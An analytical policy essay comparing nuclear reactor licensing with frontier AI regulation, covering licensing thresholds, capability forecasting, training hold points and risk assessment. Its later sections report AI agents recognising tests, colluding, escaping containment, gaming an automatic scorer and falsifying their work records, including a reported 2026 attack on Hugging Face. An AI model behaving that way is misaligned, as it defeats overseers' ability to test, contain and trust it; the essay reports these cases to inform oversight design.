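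Maldonado would replace the compute threshold with a definition based on dangerous capabilities, which a federal standards body would update. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of testing whether a model can find software vulnerabilities. Such a test is closer to the hazard than training compute is, but it comes too late to help a regulator decide whether a training run may begin. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brought them under regulation. A capability test therefore makes more sense as a condition of release for developers who already need a licence for some other reason.

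### The use

Reactor licences depend partly on use, which the applicant can state because a reactor has one main purpose. But the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list what customers will do with it.

Texas's HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, shows how broadly a rule about uses can apply. It would have required companies to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect people's access to jobs, loans, insurance and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that its definition of a decision was so broad that a business might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

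Regulating uses is still the best way to deal with harms that depend on the setting. A hospital or a bank can explain what it wants a model to do, and its existing regulator knows what can go wrong. But users can't usually detect a dangerous property that a model acquired in training, and criminals won't apply for a licence. A licence for customers also wouldn't have covered the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's own models. Licensing uses can add to the regulation of frontier models, but on its own it would address the largest risks too late.

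### The developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the company instead. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI developers to banks, which the United States regulates largely as institutions because their products change quickly and a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulators approve individual products, but a drug doesn't change after it leaves the factory.

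A rule for the whole company covers hazards that a rule for individual models would miss. A developer might fail to protect a secret training method or to vet an employee who later sabotages its safety systems. It might also combine two models that are each harmless alone. The company is also a more stable target, because the list of frontier firms changes more slowly than the list of models.

The nuclear precedent supports both licensing AI developers and reviewing their models. In an essay on insurance, Reddy argues that AI rules should apply to companies because nuclear regulation applies to licensed operators, not to individual reactor components. The operator does hold the licence, but the NRC also approves the design and the site, and it would not let even a competent company run a reactor with an unsafe design.

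Financial tests can use revenue or spending. California reserves its strictest rules for frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The Great American AI Act, the House draft from which the FRONTIER Act came, used the same figure and also required that the company had trained a frontier model (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). A revenue test exempts small companies, but it also exempts a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing. Spending is more closely tied to the activity that creates the risk, but the law would need to count affiliated companies' spending together so that a group could not split up to stay below the limit.

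Neither test would cover the 22-megawatt cluster. It would cost about $850 million to build at Epoch's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, and a developer who rented it for 100 days would pay far less. A company could therefore reproduce the example model two years later without spending $1 billion in any year.

### The National AI Charter Act

On 1 October 2026, Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, released the broadest American proposal for licensing companies. It would require every AI company to have a federal charter to do business in the United States. *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (Office of Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal, 2026) describes the system as a combination of national bank charters and the testing that the government requires for nuclear materials and dangerous weapons. The proposal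 is a policy framework, and Jayapal has not yet introduced a bill.

Rep. Pramila Jayapal's bill would require every AI company to hold a federal charter. Congress would have to approve the charter of any company worth $1 billion or more, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A new National AI Charter Authority would approve the rest, and all charters would need reapproval every ten years. Executives would certify compliance each quarter under penalty of perjury. Before releasing a high-risk system, a company would have to show in an isolated government facility that the system was safe. The government could revoke a charter after serious misconduct, which Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* likens to a corporate death penalty.

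The framework resembles a reactor licence more closely than the other proposals do, because it requires permission for the company and separate approval for its riskier products. Much of the oversight would come from the product approvals, because the example developer would issue about 60 updates between charter decisions. A review every ten years could judge the company's management but not its current model.

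Other parts of the framework fit the nuclear comparison badly. Legislators, rather than a specialist agency like the NRC, would vote on the most important applicants. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, which would make the existing split between data-centre landlord and tenant a legal requirement. Meta both owns and uses its Prometheus data centre, so it would presumably have to give up one role. The authority would also have to supervise two companies for every training run. The framework doesn't define "AI company", so a firm that sells transcription software or a shop that has built its own chatbot might need a charter.

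The table applies five tests to a start-up that has little revenue, spends less than $1 billion a year, and trains a model that matches the example model two years later using 5.6 × 10^25 operations.

| Proposal or law | Test | Would it cover the start-up? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations in training | Yes, unless the developer shows that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones |
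| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; the strictest duties also require $500 million in revenue | No |
| FRONTIER Act, heaviest duties | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | No |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law | More than $1 billion a year in AI research and development | No |
| National AI Charter Act framework | Being an "AI company" | Yes, if it counts as one |

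### The developer as licensee

Regulators can still define what needs a licence, but not in the same way as for nuclear reactors. The developer should hold the licence, because it chooses the training data, controls the model until release and can be held responsible for both. The authority should also require data-centre owners to register large clusters and report their biggest customers, since a developer that wants to avoid a licence won't report itself. Either high spending or a large training run should be enough to require a licence, so that neither a rich company training smaller models nor an obscure one with no revenue can avoid it. The licensed developer would then need approval for particular models, while hospitals, banks and other users would remain under their existing regulators.

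This arrangement still depends on models below the compute threshold not being dangerous, a condition that *The Closing Window* identifies for any training threshold. If the start-up's model is dangerous, the authority could lower the threshold to 5 × 10^25 operations so that the start-up needs a licence. It would then have to license everyone else who trains at that scale, and with a threefold gain each year it would face the same decision again within months.

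## Reviewing before building: known reactor physics and unknown model capabilities

A construction permit is useful only if the applicant can make reliable predictions about a machine that doesn't exist yet. The builder of a light-water reactor can predict a great deal, because the plant's behaviour follows from quantities physicists have already measured. An AI developer planning a large training run can accurately predict the model's loss (its average prediction error), but a regulator can infer little from that about what the model will be able to do.

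### What a reactor applicant can calculate

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. The average number of new fissions that each fission causes is called the multiplication factor, k. The reactor's power is steady when k is 1, rises when k is greater than 1 and falls when k is less than 1. Physicists have measured how readily uranium, water and steel absorb neutrons at different energies, so an engineer can calculate k before the core is built.

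Most neutrons appear at the instant of fission. With uranium-235, about 0.65% come later, as the fragments decay, some after about a minute. This small share makes a reactor controllable. Suppose k rises to 1.001 and each generation of neutrons takes a ten-thousandth of a second. Without the delayed neutrons, the power would grow about 22,000-fold in one second. With them, it makes a small initial jump and then takes more than half a minute to double, which gives the control rods time to move. Some faults, such as the sudden ejection of a control rod, could still raise k so far that the immediate neutrons alone are enough to make the power surge. The applicant has to show that such a surge would neither break open the cooling system nor damage the core so badly that water could no longer cool it.

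A rise in power also tends to limit itself, because higher temperatures normally lower k. As the fuel heats up, its uranium-238 captures more neutrons. As the water heats up, it becomes less dense and slows fewer neutrons to the speeds at which they split uranium-235 efficiently. The fuel effect is almost immediate, so it can limit even a surge that is too fast for the control rods.

A reactor still produces heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fission fragments keep decaying. The example reactor's heat output would fall from 3,000 megawatts to about 190 just after shutdown and about 15 a day later. Nobody can switch this heat off, but the applicant knows in advance how much to expect and can size the pumps to remove it.

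Computer codes combine these effects to simulate an accident. Engineers validate a code by comparing its results with measurements, for example from test rigs in which they break a pipe on purpose. The National Academies stress that an applicant's analyses need supporting test data. Under a long-standing NRC rule, the calculated temperature of the fuel's metal cladding may not exceed 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) in an accident where the core loses its cooling water. A reviewer can rerun the calculation and compare the result with the limit.

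### What a developer can calculate

The closest thing an AI developer has is a scaling law, a formula fitted to many small training runs that predicts how well a larger model will predict text. The measure is called the loss. For each fragment of text, or token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large sample. A lower loss means better prediction. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann and colleagues, gave the best-known version:

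L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from the small runs.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated the constants from 240 runs that they reconstructed from a published graph. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann's team trained to test their findings, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of data, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The formula then gives:

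L = 1.817 + 482.01 / (7 × 10^10)^0.3478 + 2085.43 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.3658 ≈ 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974

Hoffmann's original constants give 1.92, which is less than 3% lower even though the original estimate was faulty. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the fitting program had stopped too early, and that Hoffmann's team would have needed more than 600,000 training runs to justify the precision it reported. The team had probably made fewer than 500. The error became public only after two years, so an authority that relies on scaling laws should require the data behind them.

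The same formula predicts a loss of 1.87 for the example AI model. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a model with a trillion parameters and 5 × 10^26 operations would be trained on about 83 trillion tokens. With about 850 times Chinchilla's computation, the typical probability it assigns to the correct next token rises from about 14% to 15.5%. That improvement might come with large gains in programming or biology, but the formula contains no term for either.

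Even the loss forecast is less certain when extrapolated this far. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula on runs larger than those used to fit it and found that its predictions got worse as the gap in computation grew. Loss is also an imperfect guide to ability. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with nearly identical losses differed substantially on practical tasks.

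### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022 many researchers thought that some model abilities could not be forecast. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic problems until training reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when the score jumped. Google's LaMDA needed about 10^23 operations for the same jump.

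Experts can misread why a model fails a test. Even at its largest size, GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected the model's architecture or training objective. Google later scored above chance with PaLM, a model of the same general kind trained with about eight times the computation.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came from the scoring. If a five-digit sum counts as correct only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right half the time will get about 3% of the sums right, while one that gets each digit right 90% of the time will get about 59%. Accuracy on each digit may therefore improve steadily while the score seems to jump. When they gave partial credit for GPT-3's answers, the jump became a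 smooth rise. Using more test questions, they also found that small models scored above chance, which a short test had missed. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tasks appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

Wei's team had anticipated part of this. The loss on six such tasks improved in small models even while the scores stayed near chance, but the team couldn't use this to predict when the scores would rise. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, reports that some discontinuities remain under smoother measures. For example, training runs that differ only in their random starting numbers can fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without.

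Schaeffer's argument is less reassuring for a regulator than it might seem. Many dangerous tasks are all-or-nothing. For example, an attack on a computer network that gets nine out of ten steps right will usually fail. A smoother measure could give early warning, but only if someone finds one that tracks the dangerous task and collects enough data on it before the large training run begins.

### Forecasts in 2025 and 2026

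Recent forecasts of ordinary benchmark scores have been fairly accurate under controlled conditions. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained a series of models at Apple and predicted the scores of larger ones from training computation alone. The average error was 2.0 percentage points across twelve benchmarks, including 0.5 points on a set of science questions and 5.6 on school mathematics problems. They also note that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average success on a programming test from models trained with a thousandth of the computation, although some individual problems did not follow the trend.

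Apple's largest models used about 4 × 10^22 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the example model's total. That was at most 6.7 times as many as were used by the models on which the forecast was based. The team also left out any run that scored less than five points above chance, because such scores were too noisy. Small models may produce only such scores when tested for a dangerous ability they barely have.

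Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found benchmark scores much harder to forecast. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, they re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and saw smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the rest, scores jumped, fell with scale, moved erratically or had no trend. Two studies that set up the same common-sense test differently, for example with a different number of answer choices, found different patterns. Lourie's team acknowledge that better methods may solve some of these problems. For now, an applicant who wants to rely on a forecast should have to show that it works for the particular test and training method.

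Forecasting is harder for the best models acting as agents, working through long tasks with tools. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six forecasting methods on past models. The best method had a typical error of 8.2 percentage points on the leading models' benchmark scores, and the worst 19.7. In two of three comparisons, a model's release date predicted its performance better than its training computation did. The paper forecast that in January 2026 agents would solve 54% of the problems in a software-repair test with simple scaffolding, and 87% with the best available. This difference alone adds 33 points of uncertainty, because an applicant can't know before training what scaffolds other people will later build.

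ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out, shows how quickly a score can rise from near zero. The best score at its release in March 2026 was 0.50%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% in September on the standard harness, which allows a direct comparison with the March score, and 99.9% on a harness with OpenAI's own memory features. Apple's method would have discarded the March score as too close to zero. The rise spans models from different companies, so it doesn't test one developer's scaling law, and playing unfamiliar games isn't itself dangerous. But a reviewer in March who took the low score as evidence that the next generation of models would also score low would have been badly wrong.

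Forecasts of dangerous behaviour are fewer and have worked less well. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) used a sample of test results to estimate how often a finished model would do something rare and harmful in wide use. In a trial on toxic prompts from real users, the forecast was too low for all eleven models. Training the models to fail more predictably cut the squared error by a factor of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, which is promising but requires changing the model. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) asked AI models to read a set of data before it was used for fine-tuning and predict what bad behaviour it would cause. Leading models were not naturally good at this. An authority could ask applicants for such forecasts, but it would be unwise to approve a training run based on one.

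### Reactors were not always so predictable

The first reactors were licensed before most of the analysis that now supports a licence existed. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which licensed reactors until the NRC took over in 1975, relied at first on keeping them far from people. In 1950 its safety advisers proposed that nobody should live within a set radius of a reactor, calculated in miles as a hundredth of the square root of its heat output in kilowatts. For the example reactor, that is about 17 miles, which would have ruled out most sites near the cities that would use the electricity.

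The AEC came to accept strong containment buildings as a partial substitute for distance. Applicants described a "maximum credible accident" and showed that people nearby would be safe if it happened. Experts chose that accident largely by judgement, since nobody could yet calculate how likely different failures were. Regulators sometimes approved construction with incomplete technical information. In a permit for an Atomics International reactor, now on file at the NRC, they found only that "a nuclear reactor of the general type planned" could operate at the site without undue risk, and that the missing information would follow.

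In the early 1970s, experts still disputed whether emergency cooling would keep the core from melting after a pipe break. Engineers in Idaho tested it on a small mock-up in late 1970, and most of the water escaped through the break without cooling the core. The mock-up differed from a real reactor in ways that made the result hard to interpret. The AEC issued interim rules in 1971 and opened public hearings on them in January 1972, where some of the government's own experts testified that the computer codes were not good enough. The cladding limit of 2,200°F comes from the rule that followed. By then the AEC had already licensed large plants that relied on emergency cooling.

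The Soviet reactor at Chernobyl had a more basic flaw. Most of its control rods had a graphite section below the part that absorbed neutrons. When operators inserted a fully withdrawn rod, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so k rose there before the absorbing part arrived. Boiling also raised k in this design, whereas it lowers k in a light-water reactor. On 26 April 1986, with nearly all the rods withdrawn, the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button and the power surged.

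Known physics therefore did not guarantee a safe design or a competent review. The contrast with AI holds for mature light-water reactors, which have decades of operating data and codes tested against that data, but it is weaker for first-of-a-kind reactors. The National Academies warn that sodium coolant has often caused leaks and fires, and that the makers of molten-salt reactors will have to deal with corrosion and with salt freezing in the pipes. Designers of these reactors can still calculate k and the heat after shutdown, but they have less evidence about how materials and safety systems will perform. Frontier AI developers are nearly always building a first-of-a-kind system, and they don't have even an equivalent of k to calculate.

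### Granting a permit on an incomplete design

Under 10 CFR 50.35, the NRC may issue a construction permit for a reactor while some technical information is missing. The applicant must describe the main features of the design, identify the safety features that need more research and commit to a programme that will settle the open questions. The NRC must find reasonable assurance that these questions will be settled by the latest completion date for construction, and that the plant can run at the site without undue risk. The permit does not approve the safety of any particular feature unless the applicant asks for that, and the NRC cannot issue an operating licence until it has the final safety analysis. Part 53, the newer route, also lets an applicant supply some design information later, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Issuance of construction permits*.

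Prior review can still work for AI if it is adapted to resemble this kind of permit. The developer would describe the training data, the planned computation and the security around the weights. It would list the dangerous abilities the model might acquire, say how it would test for each one, and submit its forecasts along with the errors in its earlier ones. The authority would approve the plan for the training run and decide on the finished model later.

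The reactor version depends on the fact that a half-built plant without fuel cannot have a nuclear accident. A half-trained model already has abilities and may cause harm during tests, before release. The authority therefore can't leave all its checks until the end, and how operators start up a new reactor is a better guide to what it should do.

After loading the fuel, the operators start the chain reaction at very low power. They measure the strength of the control rods and the temperature feedback, then raise the power in stages. At each stage they compare the measurements with the predictions. If a result falls outside the agreed range, they stop and find out why, even if the value itself would be safe, because the calculations behind the later stages may also be wrong.

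### Hold points during training

In AI, the equivalent is a hold point, where training stops until the developer has tested a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and somebody has authorised the next stage. Abilities tend to follow multiples of computation more closely than elapsed time, so the holds could come at each doubling of computation. For the example model's 145-day run, they might fall at an eighth, a quarter and a half of the planned computation, or about days 18, 36 and 73, with a full evaluation at the end. A forecast of the finished model's abilities would have to cover an eightfold increase in computation if made at the first hold, but only a doubling if made at the third.

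Checkpoints also give forecasters more data. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) predicts a model's later scores from its earlier ones and from its loss on individual tokens. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a conventional scaling law. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring forecasters to state in advance when an ability will appear, give a range, and have their method tested blind and checked for false alarms. It met that standard for induction heads, small mechanisms that help a language model continue a repeated pattern. These are much simpler than the ability to carry out a cyberattack, but a licence could still require developers to submit their forecasts in the same way before each stage.

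One trigger for a stop would be a model reaching a set score on a test of a dangerous ability. That score has to be below the level the authority wants to prevent. The NRC similarly requires a reactor's automatic protection to act early enough to correct a problem before the plant exceeds a safety limit.

Suppose the authority doesn't want a model under the existing security to solve more than 50% of a set of 200 hacking tasks, and that earlier models gained up to 15 points with each doubling of computation. If the developer stopped only at 50%, the model could pass the limit between two holds. Stopping at 35% leaves room for a 15-point gain. With 200 tasks, chance could move the measured score by about 7 points either way, so a careful authority would set the trigger at 28%.

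The other trigger would be a score well outside the forecast range, whether or not it indicates a dangerous capability. If the score is far above the range, the next stage may also produce more capability than expected. A score far below it may mean that the test is not showing all that the model can do.

The developer should not be able to restart a stopped training run without the authority's approval. When a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the operator has to shut it down and may not resume operation until the NRC allows it. After training stops, the authority could require stronger security or different data before the run continues, or it could end the run.

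### How a hold point fails

A checkpoint can seem less capable than the model it will become because it has usually not had the later fine-tuning, which brings out abilities latent in the weights. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites studies in which fine-tuning led to large differences between models trained with similar amounts of computation. The developer would need to fine-tune a copy of each checkpoint before testing it, and to give the copy good tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, scored about 33% on the software-repair test with a simple scaffold built by Pimpale and colleagues, and 62.2% with the best public scaffold.

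The assumed growth rate may also be wrong. The margin in the hacking example allows for 15 points per doubling, but an ability that appears suddenly could go from 10% to 60% between two holds. More frequent holds would reduce this risk but cost more. If chips rent for $2 an hour, leaving the example developer's 100,000 chips idle costs $4.8 million a day. Developers will therefore want to keep training while the tests run. That might be acceptable for a day or two, but if the tests take a month, the authority will be deciding about an outdated version of the model.

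Tests at a hold point can also reveal a hazard that then goes uncorrected. In 1983, during start-up tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, engineers found that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power. Ignalina's reactors were of the same general type as Chernobyl's. The designers informed other plants and proposed changes, but the reactors kept running, and the Chernobyl rods still had the flaw in 1986.

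## Analysing failures when the cause may be an adversary or the model itself

The control-rod flaw at Chernobyl was a single defect that engineers already knew about. More often, a serious reactor accident requires several failures at once, and an authority has to judge which combinations are plausible. Nuclear engineers do this with probabilistic risk assessment. *Nuclear power's new rule book* (Joslin, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) reduces the method to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be.

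The method works well for failures caused by worn parts or tired operators, but much less well for deliberate ones, which with AI could be caused by a user, a thief or the model itself.

### Failure rates and shared causes

An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works. In an invented plant, a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and either of two emergency pumps can keep the core covered. After the break, the tree branches on whether pump A works. If pump A fails, the tree branches again on whether pump B works, and the core is damaged only if both fail.

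A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its causes. Suppose a reactor has two pumps, either of which can cool the core after a pipe break. Pump A delivers no water if its motor doesn't start (4 times in 1,000 demands), its valve sticks (3), its power supply fails (2) or a worker left the valve closed after maintenance (1). Any one of these is enough, so the analyst adds them and gets 10 in 1,000, or 1 in 100. The core loses its cooling only if both pumps fail, so the analyst multiplies 1/100 by 1/100 and gets 1 in 10,000. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the core is damaged once in 10 million years.

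The multiplication is valid only if the pumps fail independently. Two pumps from the same factory may have the same defect, and a worker who left one valve closed may have left the other closed too. Engineers call this common-cause failure. If 5% of each pump's failures have a cause that also disables the other pump, the chance that both fail is:

0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0005 + 0.00009 ≈ 6 in 10,000

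That is about six times the earlier figure, and most of it comes from the shared causes. A third identical pump with the same weakness would reduce it only to about 5 in 10,000, whereas three independent pumps would all fail once in a million demands. Designers therefore improve reliability more by using different types of pump, with separate power supplies and walls between them, than by adding identical ones.

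A fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama shows how a shared cause can disable several safety systems at once. On 22 March 1975, a worker using a candle to check for air leaks ignited the foam that sealed an opening where cables passed through a wall. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables. Unit 1 lost all its emergency core cooling systems, and the operators kept the core covered with pumps meant for other jobs. The NRC later required barriers or distance between the cables of redundant systems.

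Seven months after the fire, the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study, the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power plants. A team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed two plants and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 years of reactor operation. The study found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe break that regulators had concentrated on. A review panel in 1978 supported the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, a stuck valve and operators' mistakes led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The study had been more reliable on the kinds of accident to expect than on their frequency.

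If an attacker destroys the room containing the controls for both pumps, both will almost always fail, however reliable each one is in normal use. The analyst can't correct the calculation by estimating how often such attacks occur, because attackers choose the time and the target and adapt to the defences they find.

### How the NRC deals with attackers

The NRC handles deliberate attacks separately from accidents. Its rules set out a design basis threat, a description of the attackers a plant must be able to defeat. The public version includes well-trained people who are willing to die, help from an employee, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The NRC keeps secret the details, such as the number of attackers.

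The plant's owner then identifies target sets, which are groups of equipment that attackers would have to disable together to cause a dangerous release. A target set resembles a combination of failures in a fault tree, but the analysis assigns it no failure rate. The owner must show that the plant's alarms, barriers and armed guards would stop the attackers in time. These defences are tested in mock attacks called force-on-force exercises, for which the NRC runs its own inspection programme.

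In 2007 the NRC decided that owners did not have to defend their plants against terrorists in aircraft, according to C&EN's *Nuclear sites need not plan for air attack*. The NRC left that defence to other parts of the government, such as the military, but still required owners to be able to limit the effects of large fires and explosions.

The NRC also keeps its safety and security reviews apart. *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that a rule the NRC published on 17 November 2026 describes threat assessment, physical security and mock attacks as outside its reactor safety committee's reviews. But the separation isn't complete. Campbell notes that Part 53 makes probabilistic risk assessment central to security planning too. Joslin and colleagues want probabilistic methods for security risks so that the NRC can compare costs and benefits.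 A defender can use such methods to identify which equipment matters most, but not to estimate reliably how often attacks will occur.

In June 2026 the NRC proposed replacing many of its detailed security requirements with broader performance standards. Its chairman said the old rules reflected the threats and technologies of the past (NRC, 2026). Under the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), owners could choose to analyse "achievable target sets", meaning target sets that the assumed attackers could disable and whose loss would lead irreversibly to a release above set doses. A plant that had no achievable target sets, even if guards and operators did not act, would be exempt from most of the physical security rules for reactors.

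The proposal would also remove the minimum of ten armed responders at a site. Owners could rely on the police instead, but would need the Commission's approval to rely on outside forces alone. Guards would have two tactical drills a year instead of four. Each guard would have to join a full mock attack every three years instead of every year, though the plant would still hold at least one mock attack a year. "High assurance" would become "reasonable assurance", which the Commission decided in 2016 meant the same thing in practice. The NRC expects the whole package, which also covers drug testing and spent-fuel storage, to save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years.

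There is a good case for letting a plant with strong built-in protection have fewer guards. But once the rules no longer set a minimum number, more depends on the owner's analysis and on the exercises that test it. The same proposal would also give individual guards less practice.

An AI authority could write a design basis threat too. For the example model, it might describe ten skilled attackers with $1 million, three months and one employee's password, and require the developer to show that this group couldn't steal the weights. Hired testers would then try to steal them. The government would be responsible for defending against stronger attackers, such as a foreign intelligence service. The authority would have to revise the description often, because attackers can use newer AI models.

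### Three sources of failure in an AI model

Some AI failures are ordinary errors, such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine or deleting the wrong file, and failure rates are useful for analysing them. If a model makes no such mistake on 3,000 tasks that fairly represent its real work, an analyst can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A model that handles 100 million requests a day could still make up to 100,000 errors a day at that rate, so the test has to be far larger if each error could do serious harm.

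Copies of a model also share their weights, so any weakness in the weights is a common cause of failure. An input that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others. A hospital that asks two copies to check each other gets much less protection than it would from two independent checks.

The second source is human misuse, where somebody tries to get harmful help from a model that is supposed to refuse. Suppose the model's refusals and a separate filter each fail once in 100 attempts, independently. Together they would fail once in 10,000, but a user who makes 10,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A user who finds one wording that defeats both safeguards can repeat it and tell other people, and the old failure rate no longer predicts how often the safeguards fail. The developer can make the more limited claim that a team of a stated size, using stated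 tools, failed to defeat the safeguards in a stated time.

The model itself is the hardest source of failure to analyse, because it may behave differently when somebody is testing it. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes a joint study with OpenAI of whether models covertly pursue aims their developers did not intend. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about rules against such behaviour before acting. OpenAI reported that covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of tests for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, although rare serious failures remained.

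Part of that improvement may have come from models recognising the tests. After the training, remarks about possibly being tested appeared in 5.5% of cases for o4-mini, up from 0.9%, and in 4.5% for o3, up from 2.3%. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* also reports a much larger rise, from 2% to 20.6%, during an experimental OpenAI training run for capabilities alone, with no safety training, though this single run may not be typical of released models. When the researchers added or removed such remarks in the models' written reasoning, the rate of covert actions changed, which is stronger evidence than a correlation that recognising a test affects behaviour.

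A hypothetical example shows how a model's ability to recognise tests affects its measured failure rate. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the tests it doesn't recognise and in none of those it does. If it recognises 2% of the tests, the measured rate is 4.9%. The rate falls to 4.0% if it recognises 20.6% of them and to 0.5% if it recognises 90%, even though its behaviour in real use hasn't improved. Running more tests of the same kind would make the measured rate more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

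### Tests that reached real systems in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking ability. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, which worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

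Many of the agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks. They looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, and the group achieved things that METR thinks single agents could not have. A fault tree that treated each agent's isolation as a separate safeguard would have been badly wrong, because once the agents could share what they found, hundreds of them could use a weakness that one had discovered.

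The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own work, because they wrongly expected the scorer to check those records. METR found falsified passages, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Reactor analysts build their failure rates from maintenance logs, which the equipment itself can't edit. An AI developer could use its records in the same way only if it kept them where the model couldn't alter them.

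METR's findings have limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts, though they say these tools are often unreliable. Their data also missed a small part of the activity. OpenAI published its own findings on the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), but METR had not seen them beforehand and did not check them.

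On 20 September a network configuration error let another OpenAI model out of its test environment and onto the live internet, this time during training. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

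OpenAI also replayed the July records through its new monitoring system, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Engineers built the system knowing what had happened in July, so the September incident is a better test, though it is only one case.

METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. We can't calculate a failure rate from this count because nobody has published how many comparable runs there were or how many incidents went unnoticed. But the incidents show that a developer's intention to close a test environment isn't enough to assume it is safe. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting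 harder* (2026) reports that laboratories can no longer guarantee containment under current systems.

### Risk assessment in broad bands

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to keep the nuclear method while accepting that the usual fault trees don't fit. Nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, the way an analyst can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers. A model can also find routes to failure that the analyst left out.

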